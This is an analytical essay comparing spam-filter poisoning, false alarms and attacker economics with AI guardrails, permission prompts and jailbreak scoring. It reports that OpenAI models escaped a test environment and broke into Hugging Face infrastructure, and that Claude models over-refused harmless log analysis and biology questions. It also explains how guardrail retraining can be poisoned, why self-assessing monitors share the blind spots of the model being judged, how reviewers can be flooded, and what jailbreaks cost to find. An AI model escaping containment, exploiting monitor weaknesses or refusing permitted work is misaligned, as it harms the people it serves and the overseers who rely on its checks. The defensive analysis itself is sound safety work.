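Gmail relied heavily on its users for labels. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" affected both senders' reputations and the rules the system learned. These labels were unreliable even before anyone tried to corrupt them. Many users rarely or never clicked, and those who did were only correcting mistakes, so Google had to choose examples of correctly sorted mail from messages that users hadn't labeled. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies of it could end up in the training data as legitimate mail. Google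 used various sampling rules to reduce this problem.

Spammers then began voting on their own mail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to mark incoming spam as "not spam", so the provider took longer to block the computers that had sent it. The researchers looked for clusters of suspicious accounts and found 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They rated their method nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that sent spam.

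Ignoring an account's votes is also a much milder penalty than closing it. Many of these accounts belonged to real people whose passwords had been stolen, and a user whose votes the provider wrongly ignores would probably never notice. A provider can therefore ignore votes on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups were still regularly reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them got more spam delivered, so they show only that spammers thought poisoning was worth trying.

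He recommends three defences. A provider should limit how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group. Before releasing a new classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. It should also keep a "golden dataset" of carefully chosen attacks and normal messages, and release a new classifier only if it labels them correctly.

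The golden dataset is similar to RONI, except that it tests the whole retrained classifier instead of each example. It probably has the same weakness. It can show that a new filter blocks far too much ordinary mail, but not that the filter mishandles a kind of message nobody thought to include in the dataset.

People also abuse feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein also found a black-market discussion of how to use Google against a competitor. He advises companies never to penalise anyone based on feedback alone.

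In these accounts, spammers poisoned live email filters to get their spam delivered, not to make the filters unusable. The reason is probably money. Spammers who vote for their own messages keep the benefit, but ruining a filter for everyone would help every other spammer as much as the one who paid for the attack. An attacker would also have difficulty making webmail users switch off a filter that their provider runs.

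### What outsiders can feed into a guardrail

Guardrail developers learn from outsiders, though they don't usually let users vote on what counts as harmful. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic planned to collect users' feedback about false positives and to look for jailbreaks in monitored traffic. It paid researchers for jailbreaks through a bug bounty and worked with companies that watch public forums and black markets for new ones. It also planned to retrain on synthetic variations of known jailbreaks, as Peng and colleagues had proposed, and hoped to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks.

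Google collects examples of prompt injection in much the same way. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that Google built from a catalogue of attacks, with help from researchers in its bounty programme. SecurityWeek later reported that Google had excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks from a new AI bounty, though it still encouraged people to report them. A report can therefore be useful for training even when the bounty doesn't cover it.

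The person who sends in an example and the person who decides what it means are often different:

| Outside signal | Who writes it | Who decides its label |
|---|---|---|
| "Spam" and "not spam" votes in webmail | The email's sender | The account holder who votes |
| Complaints about blocked requests | The user | Staff, by revising the classifier's rules |
| Conversations flagged by monitoring | The user and the model | A model, with people reviewing some of them |
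| Bounty reports and published attacks | Researchers and jailbreakers | Staff who check the attack |
| Synthetic variations | A language model | Whoever accepted the original example |

Complaints about blocked requests are the closest equivalent to "not spam" votes, since an attacker could send them as easily as an honest user. But when Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes rather than treating complaints as labels. Thousands of fake complaints might persuade staff to review a rule, but someone would still have to agree that the rule was wrong.

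Flagged conversations are harder to check by hand because there are so many of them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now has Claude assess each of its own conversations straight after it replies. Claude records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

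Those percentages measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't show how often both were fooled. The model that judges the conversation is also the one the user was trying to manipulate. If a user has convinced Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several, and the others should catch some of these cases.

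Guardrails may come to rely more on live traffic for training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data "more representative of production traffic" could produce better classifiers than today's mostly synthetic examples. It might also reduce the reliance on superficial features that Fomin found in public datasets. But strangers write the text in real conversations, so training on it would give attackers more opportunities to influence the classifier.

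### What 1% means

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that contaminating about 1% of a guardrail's retraining set can make it block many harmless inputs or miss many attacks, depending on the attacker's aim. They showed this on a research copy of the retraining process, built from an open guardrail and public code. Before publishing, they told the developers they thought might be affected.

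This figure and the 1% that ruined SpamBayes measure different things. The SpamBayes figure was the attacker's share of all the emails the filter had learned from. The attacker had to write and send all the emails in that 1%, and they were so long that they contained most of the words in the training data.

For the guardrail, 1% is a share of the retraining set after a language model has expanded the collected jailbreaks into many variations and the researchers have added harmless queries, so an attacker would have to contribute fewer examples than the percentage suggests. The retraining set is also small compared with the data the guardrail had already learned from, so 1% of it is a much smaller fraction of the total than 1% was for SpamBayes.

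Neither figure measures how hard it is to get a bad example accepted. Anyone could poison SpamBayes by emailing someone who used it. An attacker who wants to poison a guardrail's retraining set has to get past the developer's checks, which may be more thorough for commercial systems than for the research copy. A golden dataset would probably also catch a classifier that had started blocking ordinary requests of every kind. It would be less likely to catch the equivalent of the hidden bid, a classifier that blocked only questions about a particular company or an obscure subject.

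### Users as judges, and judges as targets

Corrupting labels directly is much harder when users don't supply them. Spammers could do it in webmail because each hijacked account could vote on whether a message was spam. Someone with a million chatbot accounts can send a million conversations but can't label any of them harmless, so they have to fool whoever does the labelling.

Email providers could trust their users' votes more than AI providers can, because email users were usually the best judges of what was spam. Google defined spam as "anything unwanted by the user", according to Taylor and colleagues, so an honest user's vote was right almost by definition. A jailbreaker would vote that the guardrail was wrong even when it was right. Victims of prompt injection have no reason to lie, but they may be unable to report many attacks because the hidden instructions are meant to escape their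 notice.

Using a small number of judges also has a disadvantage. Suppose that each user mislabels 20% of messages, independently of the others. If 11 users vote on a message, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But a judge model that mislabels a certain kind of request may do so every time, so asking it 11 times won't help much. An attacker who discovers such a mistake can exploit it without creating more accounts.

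Staff can check examples more carefully than a model can, as long as there aren't too many. Guardrails have few real examples, which makes retraining harder but also makes the examples easier to check. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google's teams reproduce each newly discovered attack, check whether they already know about it and work out what kind of attack it is before they generate variations and retrain the classifiers. Nobody could have done this for the millions of emails that passed through Gmail every day.

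Google also sets aside some of the variations to test whether the retrained classifier recognises examples it hasn't seen. This is weak protection against poisoning if the training and test examples come from the same sources, because a bad example could affect both sets. A separately collected set of ordinary requests, like Bursztein's golden dataset, would be a better check. Gavish describes another useful test, in which Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a defence on and then off.

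RONI would be harder to copy. Retraining SpamBayes on 20 emails only requires counting words, so testing every new email takes little computation. Retraining a language-model classifier hundreds of times to test each new jailbreak would be slow and take far more. A developer could instead group new examples by source, test each batch, and investigate any batch that made the classifier worse. Like RONI, batch testing would miss an attack on a subject that the test questions didn't cover.

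Poisoning a commercial guardrail is probably harder than poisoning a webmail filter was, mainly because controlling many accounts isn't enough. But part of the risk has moved to the guardrail's judge, where one mistake can matter much more than a wrong vote in webmail, which affected the label of one message among millions. A bad example that gets past the judge may become the template for many synthetic ones.

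The checks also delay the repair, because the developer has to reproduce the attack, read the variations and compare the new classifier with the old one. Attackers may be using the jailbreak in the meantime. The developer could limit the harm with a temporary block that doesn't require retraining. Gavish says Google does this for urgent prompt injections, with simple rules that it can change faster than it can retrain a model. Such rules are crude, but staff write them directly, so a planted training example can't corrupt them.

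## False alarms and tired defenders

Rules that staff write in a hurry tend to block innocent requests too, as does almost any other change that makes a filter stricter. Whether users tolerate this depends on how many false alarms they see and how many real attacks the filter stops. When attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

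Call the base rate b, the share of bad items that the classifier catches r, and the false positive rate f. The share of flags that are right is then

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of bad items, wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, and screens a million items:

| | Half of the items are bad | 1 item in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
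| Bad items | 500,000 | 100 |
| Bad items flagged | 475,000 | 95 |
| Good items flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | 8.7% |

The same classifier raises only 500 more false alarms in the second column than in the first. But the second column has only 100 bad items, so the false alarms far outnumber them. Catching more of the bad items would hardly help, because even if the classifier caught all 100, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

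Email was close to the first column because most of it was already spam by 2004. Chatbot traffic is probably much closer to the second, although the rate of 1 harmful query in 10,000 is only an assumption. The production version of Anthropic's 2026 classifier design would have refused about 500 of every million live queries. If 100 of those million were harmful and the classifier caught 95 of them, the other 405 refusals, about four in five, would have been mistakes.

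### Published error rates and closed blocklists

Large mail providers eventually got their error rates very low. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder. At that rate, someone who received 50 wanted emails a day would have at most about one every 40 days sent to the spam folder, where they could still find it.

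The 0.05% figure is a false positive rate, but the 0.1% figure isn't a false negative rate, because it also depends on how much spam people were sent. Suppose an inbox holds 999 legitimate messages and one spam message. The filter missed 0.1% of the spam if spammers sent that user 1,000 messages, but 10% if they sent only ten.

Rates this low are also hard to check against users' labels. If users marked 1% of spam as legitimate, and half of all mail was spam, a perfect filter would seem to block about 1% of legitimate mail. That is twenty times the rate Google published, and all of it would come from mistakes in the labels. Lowd and Meek had the same problem when they set their Hotmail filters to a 10% false positive rate.

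Many mail servers consulted public blocklists of addresses that sent spam, and some of these lists depended on a handful of people. Osirusoft, one of the best known, shut down in August 2003 after denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it can't respond. As it closed, it listed every address on the internet, and mail servers that still used it began rejecting mail from everyone.

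Blue Security was a company rather than a volunteer blocklist. Its software sent opt-out requests to spammers' websites on behalf of its users. Spammers responded with an attack that also disrupted other companies' sites, and Blue Security closed within weeks, in May 2006.

SORBS, a blocklist that Michelle Sullivan founded in 2001, lasted until June 2024. In a farewell message, Sullivan thanked the security company Proofpoint for keeping it going for the previous 13 years and mentioned being made redundant as part of the shutdown. Proofpoint cited the service's "sustainability". heise online's *Blocked out* called the reasons vague and reported fears that spammers, who had been interested in the project for years, might take it over. Sullivan said the list would be emptied before its domain was parked, which would let mail through instead of repeating Osirusoft's mistake.

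Attackers forced out two of these three defenders, and the third stopped because of a company's decision. Exhaustion may have played a part at Osirusoft, but there is stronger evidence that small projects couldn't survive a large attack or the loss of a sponsor than that tired volunteers were the main problem.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

A guardrail's developer can choose to accept more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic called falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 in those cases a far better experience than an outright refusal.

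The 5% figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate of the 2026 classifier design, because it is a share of sessions rather than queries. If each session has 50 exchanges and each exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 4.9% of sessions will include a fallback.

In practice the fallbacks were far from evenly spread. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, so a biologist might see them all day while an economist saw none. A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 through Claude Code:

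| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and Anthropic could have changed the classifier the next day, but the pattern is clear. The blocks were false positives because the questions were harmless, but in most cases the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

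Some users complained of stranger errors. A scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling said that nearly every session fell back on the first turn, including one in which the only message was "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which retells a report from The Register. Individual complaints like this one don't show how common such errors were.

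The wide margin also made Fable 5 hard to compare with other models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The drop moved it from second place to 94th and implies that the safeguards were triggered on roughly four in ten questions.

Fallbacks did less damage than refusals. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8, or 22.0% overall. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a fallback exactly, but a user whose request fell back still got something useful.

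### The August biology update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could now get help with tasks such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. The company said that waiting for a classifier this precise would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

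After the update, professional biologists still couldn't use the model for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Those questions went to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said this was because the same work can be helpful or dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

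*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the update as a loosening, while Anthropic said the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Both are probably right, since the rewritten rules were more detailed and Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous requests.

The 85% figure counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a looser boundary and how much from a better classifier. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement didn't include miss rates from before and after the update. The original classifier blocked nearly everything to do with biology, so many of its false positives were easy to remove, and another 85% reduction will be much harder.

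### Users who go around the filter

People who get tired of a filter's false alarms can stop using it, as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did during an emergency. In July 2026, the company discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the response team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines.

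This was a clear false positive by Anthropic's own standards. Two weeks earlier, the company had published a list of cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block, including log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware. But the text of a log, like a claim of permission, may not show whether a defender or an attacker submitted it.

In an opinion piece about what it calls the "safety penalty", Cisco Talos says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't say this in its own account. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials and attack data off other companies' servers. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The switch must have taken some time, but nobody has published an estimate.

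Talos advises security teams to measure how often their AI refuses, and suggests a gateway that automatically sends refused prompts to a less restricted model. If many companies did this, a refusal would only delay a request briefly. Talos also argues that users now lose less by switching models, because open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. A user who can get nearly the same answer elsewhere has little reason to tolerate false alarms.

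The evidence for this kind of fatigue is one well-documented case, some advice and many complaints. It doesn't show how many users have switched. Developers may also find switching hard to notice, because frustrated users stop reporting false positives once they leave.

The most promising response is to give people with a legitimate need an approved way around the filter. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and Anthropic runs similar programmes for security and life-science work. If the base rate in a vetted group is one harmful request in a million, only about one in a thousand flags from the classifier in the table would be correct, so a strict filter would do the group much more harm than good. But an attacker who gets into the group or steals a member's account would also face weaker safeguards.

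### People who approve without reading

Many coding agents, which write and run software for a user, ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Someone has to judge each request, and nearly all of them are harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for the same agent, one that asks the user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second guard produces the worse result because, by the three-hundredth routine request, its user is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through.

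There is much better evidence for this kind of fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. However, they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

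Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

The testers got worse as the sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, though, because even fresh testers missed about 83%.

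Hard-to-understand requests may explain part of the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with users' review of actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't include enough information for the user to make an informed decision (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

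The experiment has some weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product that replaces most permission requests with the classifier by default. It didn't publish the false positive rate alongside the 89%, which makes the 89% hard to judge, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%.

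Independent research points in the same direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

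*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. This matters if a tool treats past approvals as a sign of what the user wants. Many users no longer review at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

One solution is to ask users for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can act without asking, cut permission requests by 84%. But a sandbox only helps if someone sets it up correctly. Letting users choose "always allow" also saves effort, but it gradually widens what the agent can do without anyone checking.

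In Anthropic's automatic mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and Claude can't make progress. This keeps false alarms from stopping all work. But it also means that after an unusual number of alarms, the decision goes to the user, and the experiment showed that users are much worse at spotting danger.

### Staff who sort reports

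The same arithmetic applies to people who review jailbreak reports and flagged conversations. When Anthropic had Claude assess its own conversations, Claude caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, Claude would flag 78 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million. At two minutes each, one person would need about 336 hours to read them all.

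Nobody has to read every conversation, because Claude rates their urgency so that reviewers can start with the most urgent. Anthropic's draft severity scale does the same for jailbreak reports. But a serious case that gets a low score may wait a long time for human review or never get one.

An attacker could make this worse on purpose. *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists flooding human reviewers among known attacks. A public reporting programme is exposed to this because it has to accept submissions from strangers. Hundreds of plausible but worthless submissions could hide a real jailbreak, or at least delay its discovery.

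The comparison with worn-out blocklist operators is plausible, but there is hardly any evidence to test it. Anthropic hasn't published how many reports it receives, how many turn out to be useless, or how long staff stay in the job. The round-the-clock team it announced in June should at least let people work in shifts.

### The pressure to loosen

Guardrails became looser in 2026, as the history of spam filtering predicted. Most of the false alarms came from a safety margin that Anthropic had chosen, and paying customers pushed hardest to reduce them. Staff exhaustion doesn't seem to have been the reason guardrails loosened.

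When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the model's changed safeguards, lower price and new data-retention options as a response to customer feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future releases could follow the same approach, since a more intelligent model is no longer enough by itself.

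Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same thing. Part of the drop came from a new rule that lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. In July, Anthropic was still blocking many such requests on purpose, and said it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't. This policy change would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate than before.

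The change may still have been sensible. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them, and Anthropic says that neither its own tests nor outside ones found a critical jailbreak of the new safeguards. More dangerous tasks, such as penetration testing, still go to a weaker model.

Companies also face strong pressure not to loosen their filters too far, because doing so can hurt them much more than annoying a few customers. A single reported bypass led to the government order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Volunteer blocklist operators had no comparable incentive to keep going and could stop whenever they wanted.

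Paid teams and automated review should therefore prevent the kind of collapse that ended Osirusoft. But SORBS also had a corporate sponsor for 13 years, and it shut down when the sponsor decided it was no longer worth running. A developer that could be blamed for a disaster is unlikely to drop its commercial guardrail altogether. It is more likely to relax the guardrail a little with each release, because customers complain about false alarms and nobody can count the attacks that got through.

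## What a miss costs and what the attacker gains

How much a looser filter matters depends on what gets through it. One missed spam message wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time and earns the spammer, on average, a tiny fraction of a cent. One missed request for help with a weapon could do far more harm, so a miss rate that is excellent for email may be much too high for a guardrail.

### What spam earned

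*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often people bought something from spam, which outsiders had for years only been able to guess. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam and received its operators' instructions through relay machines. They ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the adverts to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy, then showed an error page instead of taking payment.

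| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails on the sending lists | 347.6 million |
| Emails that recipients' mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, with one order for every 12.4 million emails. That is about 1/120 of the estimated 0.001% response rate that Jorgensen and colleagues cited. Kanich and colleagues counted every attempt to check out as a sale, and they warn against applying their rate to other campaigns. They estimated that they saw only about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole campaign probably took in around $7,000 a day.

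Whether that was profitable depends on what the emails cost to send. A spammer's profit is roughly

$$\text{profit} = N\,(d\,c\,m - k) - F$$

Here N is the number of emails sent, d the share that reach an inbox, c the chance that an email in an inbox leads to a sale, m the spammer's earnings per sale and k the cost of sending one email. F is the fixed costs, such as programmers' pay.

Online pharmacies paid spammers about half the sale price as commission. Suppose that a spammer earns $50 per sale, that 1% of the emails reach an inbox, and that one in 125,000 of those leads to a sale. A million emails then put 10,000 adverts in inboxes and bring in 0.08 sales, or $4. Storm's campaign would have earned almost exactly that per million emails. But hiring someone to send a million emails reportedly cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that would have lost about $76. Kanich and colleagues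 concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves, using computers they already controlled.

Now suppose that the operators can send a million emails for $2.50. They make $1.50 per million before fixed costs. If a better filter raises the share of spam it catches from 99% to 99.5%, only 5,000 adverts reach inboxes, the income falls to $2, and the operators lose 50 cents on every million. The break-even point is

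$$d^{*} = \frac{k}{c\,m} = \frac{0.0000025}{0.000008 \times 50} = 0.00625$$

or 0.625% of emails delivered. A filter can therefore make this campaign unprofitable while still missing one spam message in 200. Spammers often responded to better filters by sending more, which helps to cover fixed costs as long as each email makes money. Once each email loses money, sending more only adds to the loss.

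Some misses were more harmful than an advert for pills, because Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tried to infect the recipient's computer. In one campaign of about 84 million emails, 316 people ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for the malware. That is one per 265,000 emails, almost 50 times the rate at which people tried to buy pills. Each real infection would have given Storm another computer to send spam from.

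### Banks and the total cost of spam

Filtering was only one way to cut a spammer's income. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed nearly a billion links from three months of spam and other feeds of spam-advertised sites. They also made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks handled the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by how much spam promoted them rather than by sales.

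Spammers could buy a new web address for under a dollar and rent new servers on demand, but opening a merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months and found only one new bank. They therefore thought the banks were the most promising place to intervene, although pressing each bank to drop the sellers might take longer than the sellers needed to find another one.

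Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The worldwide ratio would be higher, because the revenue figure is worldwide but the cost figure covers only the United States.

Most of this harm came from a huge number of small losses, such as time spent deleting messages and money spent on filters. A filter that halves the spam in people's inboxes roughly halves the time they waste on it, so its average miss rate is a fairly good measure of how well it protects them.

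### When one success may be enough

An average is much less informative about someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon. This attacker has no sales to lose and may need only one technique that works.

Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, or 200 if the developer halves the miss rate. At ten cents an attempt, the average cost rises from $10 to $20, while the value of success stays the same. Halving the miss rate would have ruined the spammer in the earlier example, but it hardly affects this attacker unless the extra attempts lead to a ban.

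To cause a disaster, an attacker usually needs a universal jailbreak, because a single answer is rarely enough. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies is concerned with harmful processes that take many exchanges with a model. An attacker would also need materials and practical skill. Most misses therefore won't lead to a disaster, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones might.

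### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported bypass was enough to take a leading AI model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and wrote a report on it. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on both models.

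The order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. According to DW, that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company called the jailbreak "narrow" in a statement that day.

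On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier retrained to block the bypass. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had given attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

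If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report were no reason for alarm. But someone else might have been able to do more with the same bypass. An official who saw that a safeguard had failed three days after launch might reasonably have worried about what else would get through. Anthropic said the technique worked on only one kind of borderline request, inside the safety margin, and didn't unlock any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government hasn't published a technical case for the opposite view, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspension was proportionate.

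No mail provider had to shut down because one spam message reached an inbox. Officials and providers had long accepted that filters miss some spam, and they had a rough idea of how much harm each miss did. There was no agreed way to estimate the harm from a jailbreak.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each of them on four criteria:

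| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

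The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Reviewers can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, for instance, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

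Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found it just before then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability and the attacker would gain nothing.

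Anthropic says Amazon's bypass offered little or no capability gain, which would put it at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in a scale that starts with this criterion. The criterion is still a sensible place to start, because blocking an answer does little good if the attacker can easily get it elsewhere.

Under this criterion, a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts as less severe if another company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though attackers then have more options than before. Each developer could end up excusing its own failures by pointing to the others'.

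Adding up the scores may also rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. A well-known jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly could get a higher total than a secret one that helps experts a lot. Reviewers can correct this by raising the secret jailbreak's level, but the result then depends on their judgement rather than on the scores.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The scale grades a jailbreak after someone has found it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to find one.

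The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. It combined them at random into 1,000 different attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few of these requests and ran the full set only for attacks that did well. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

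| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
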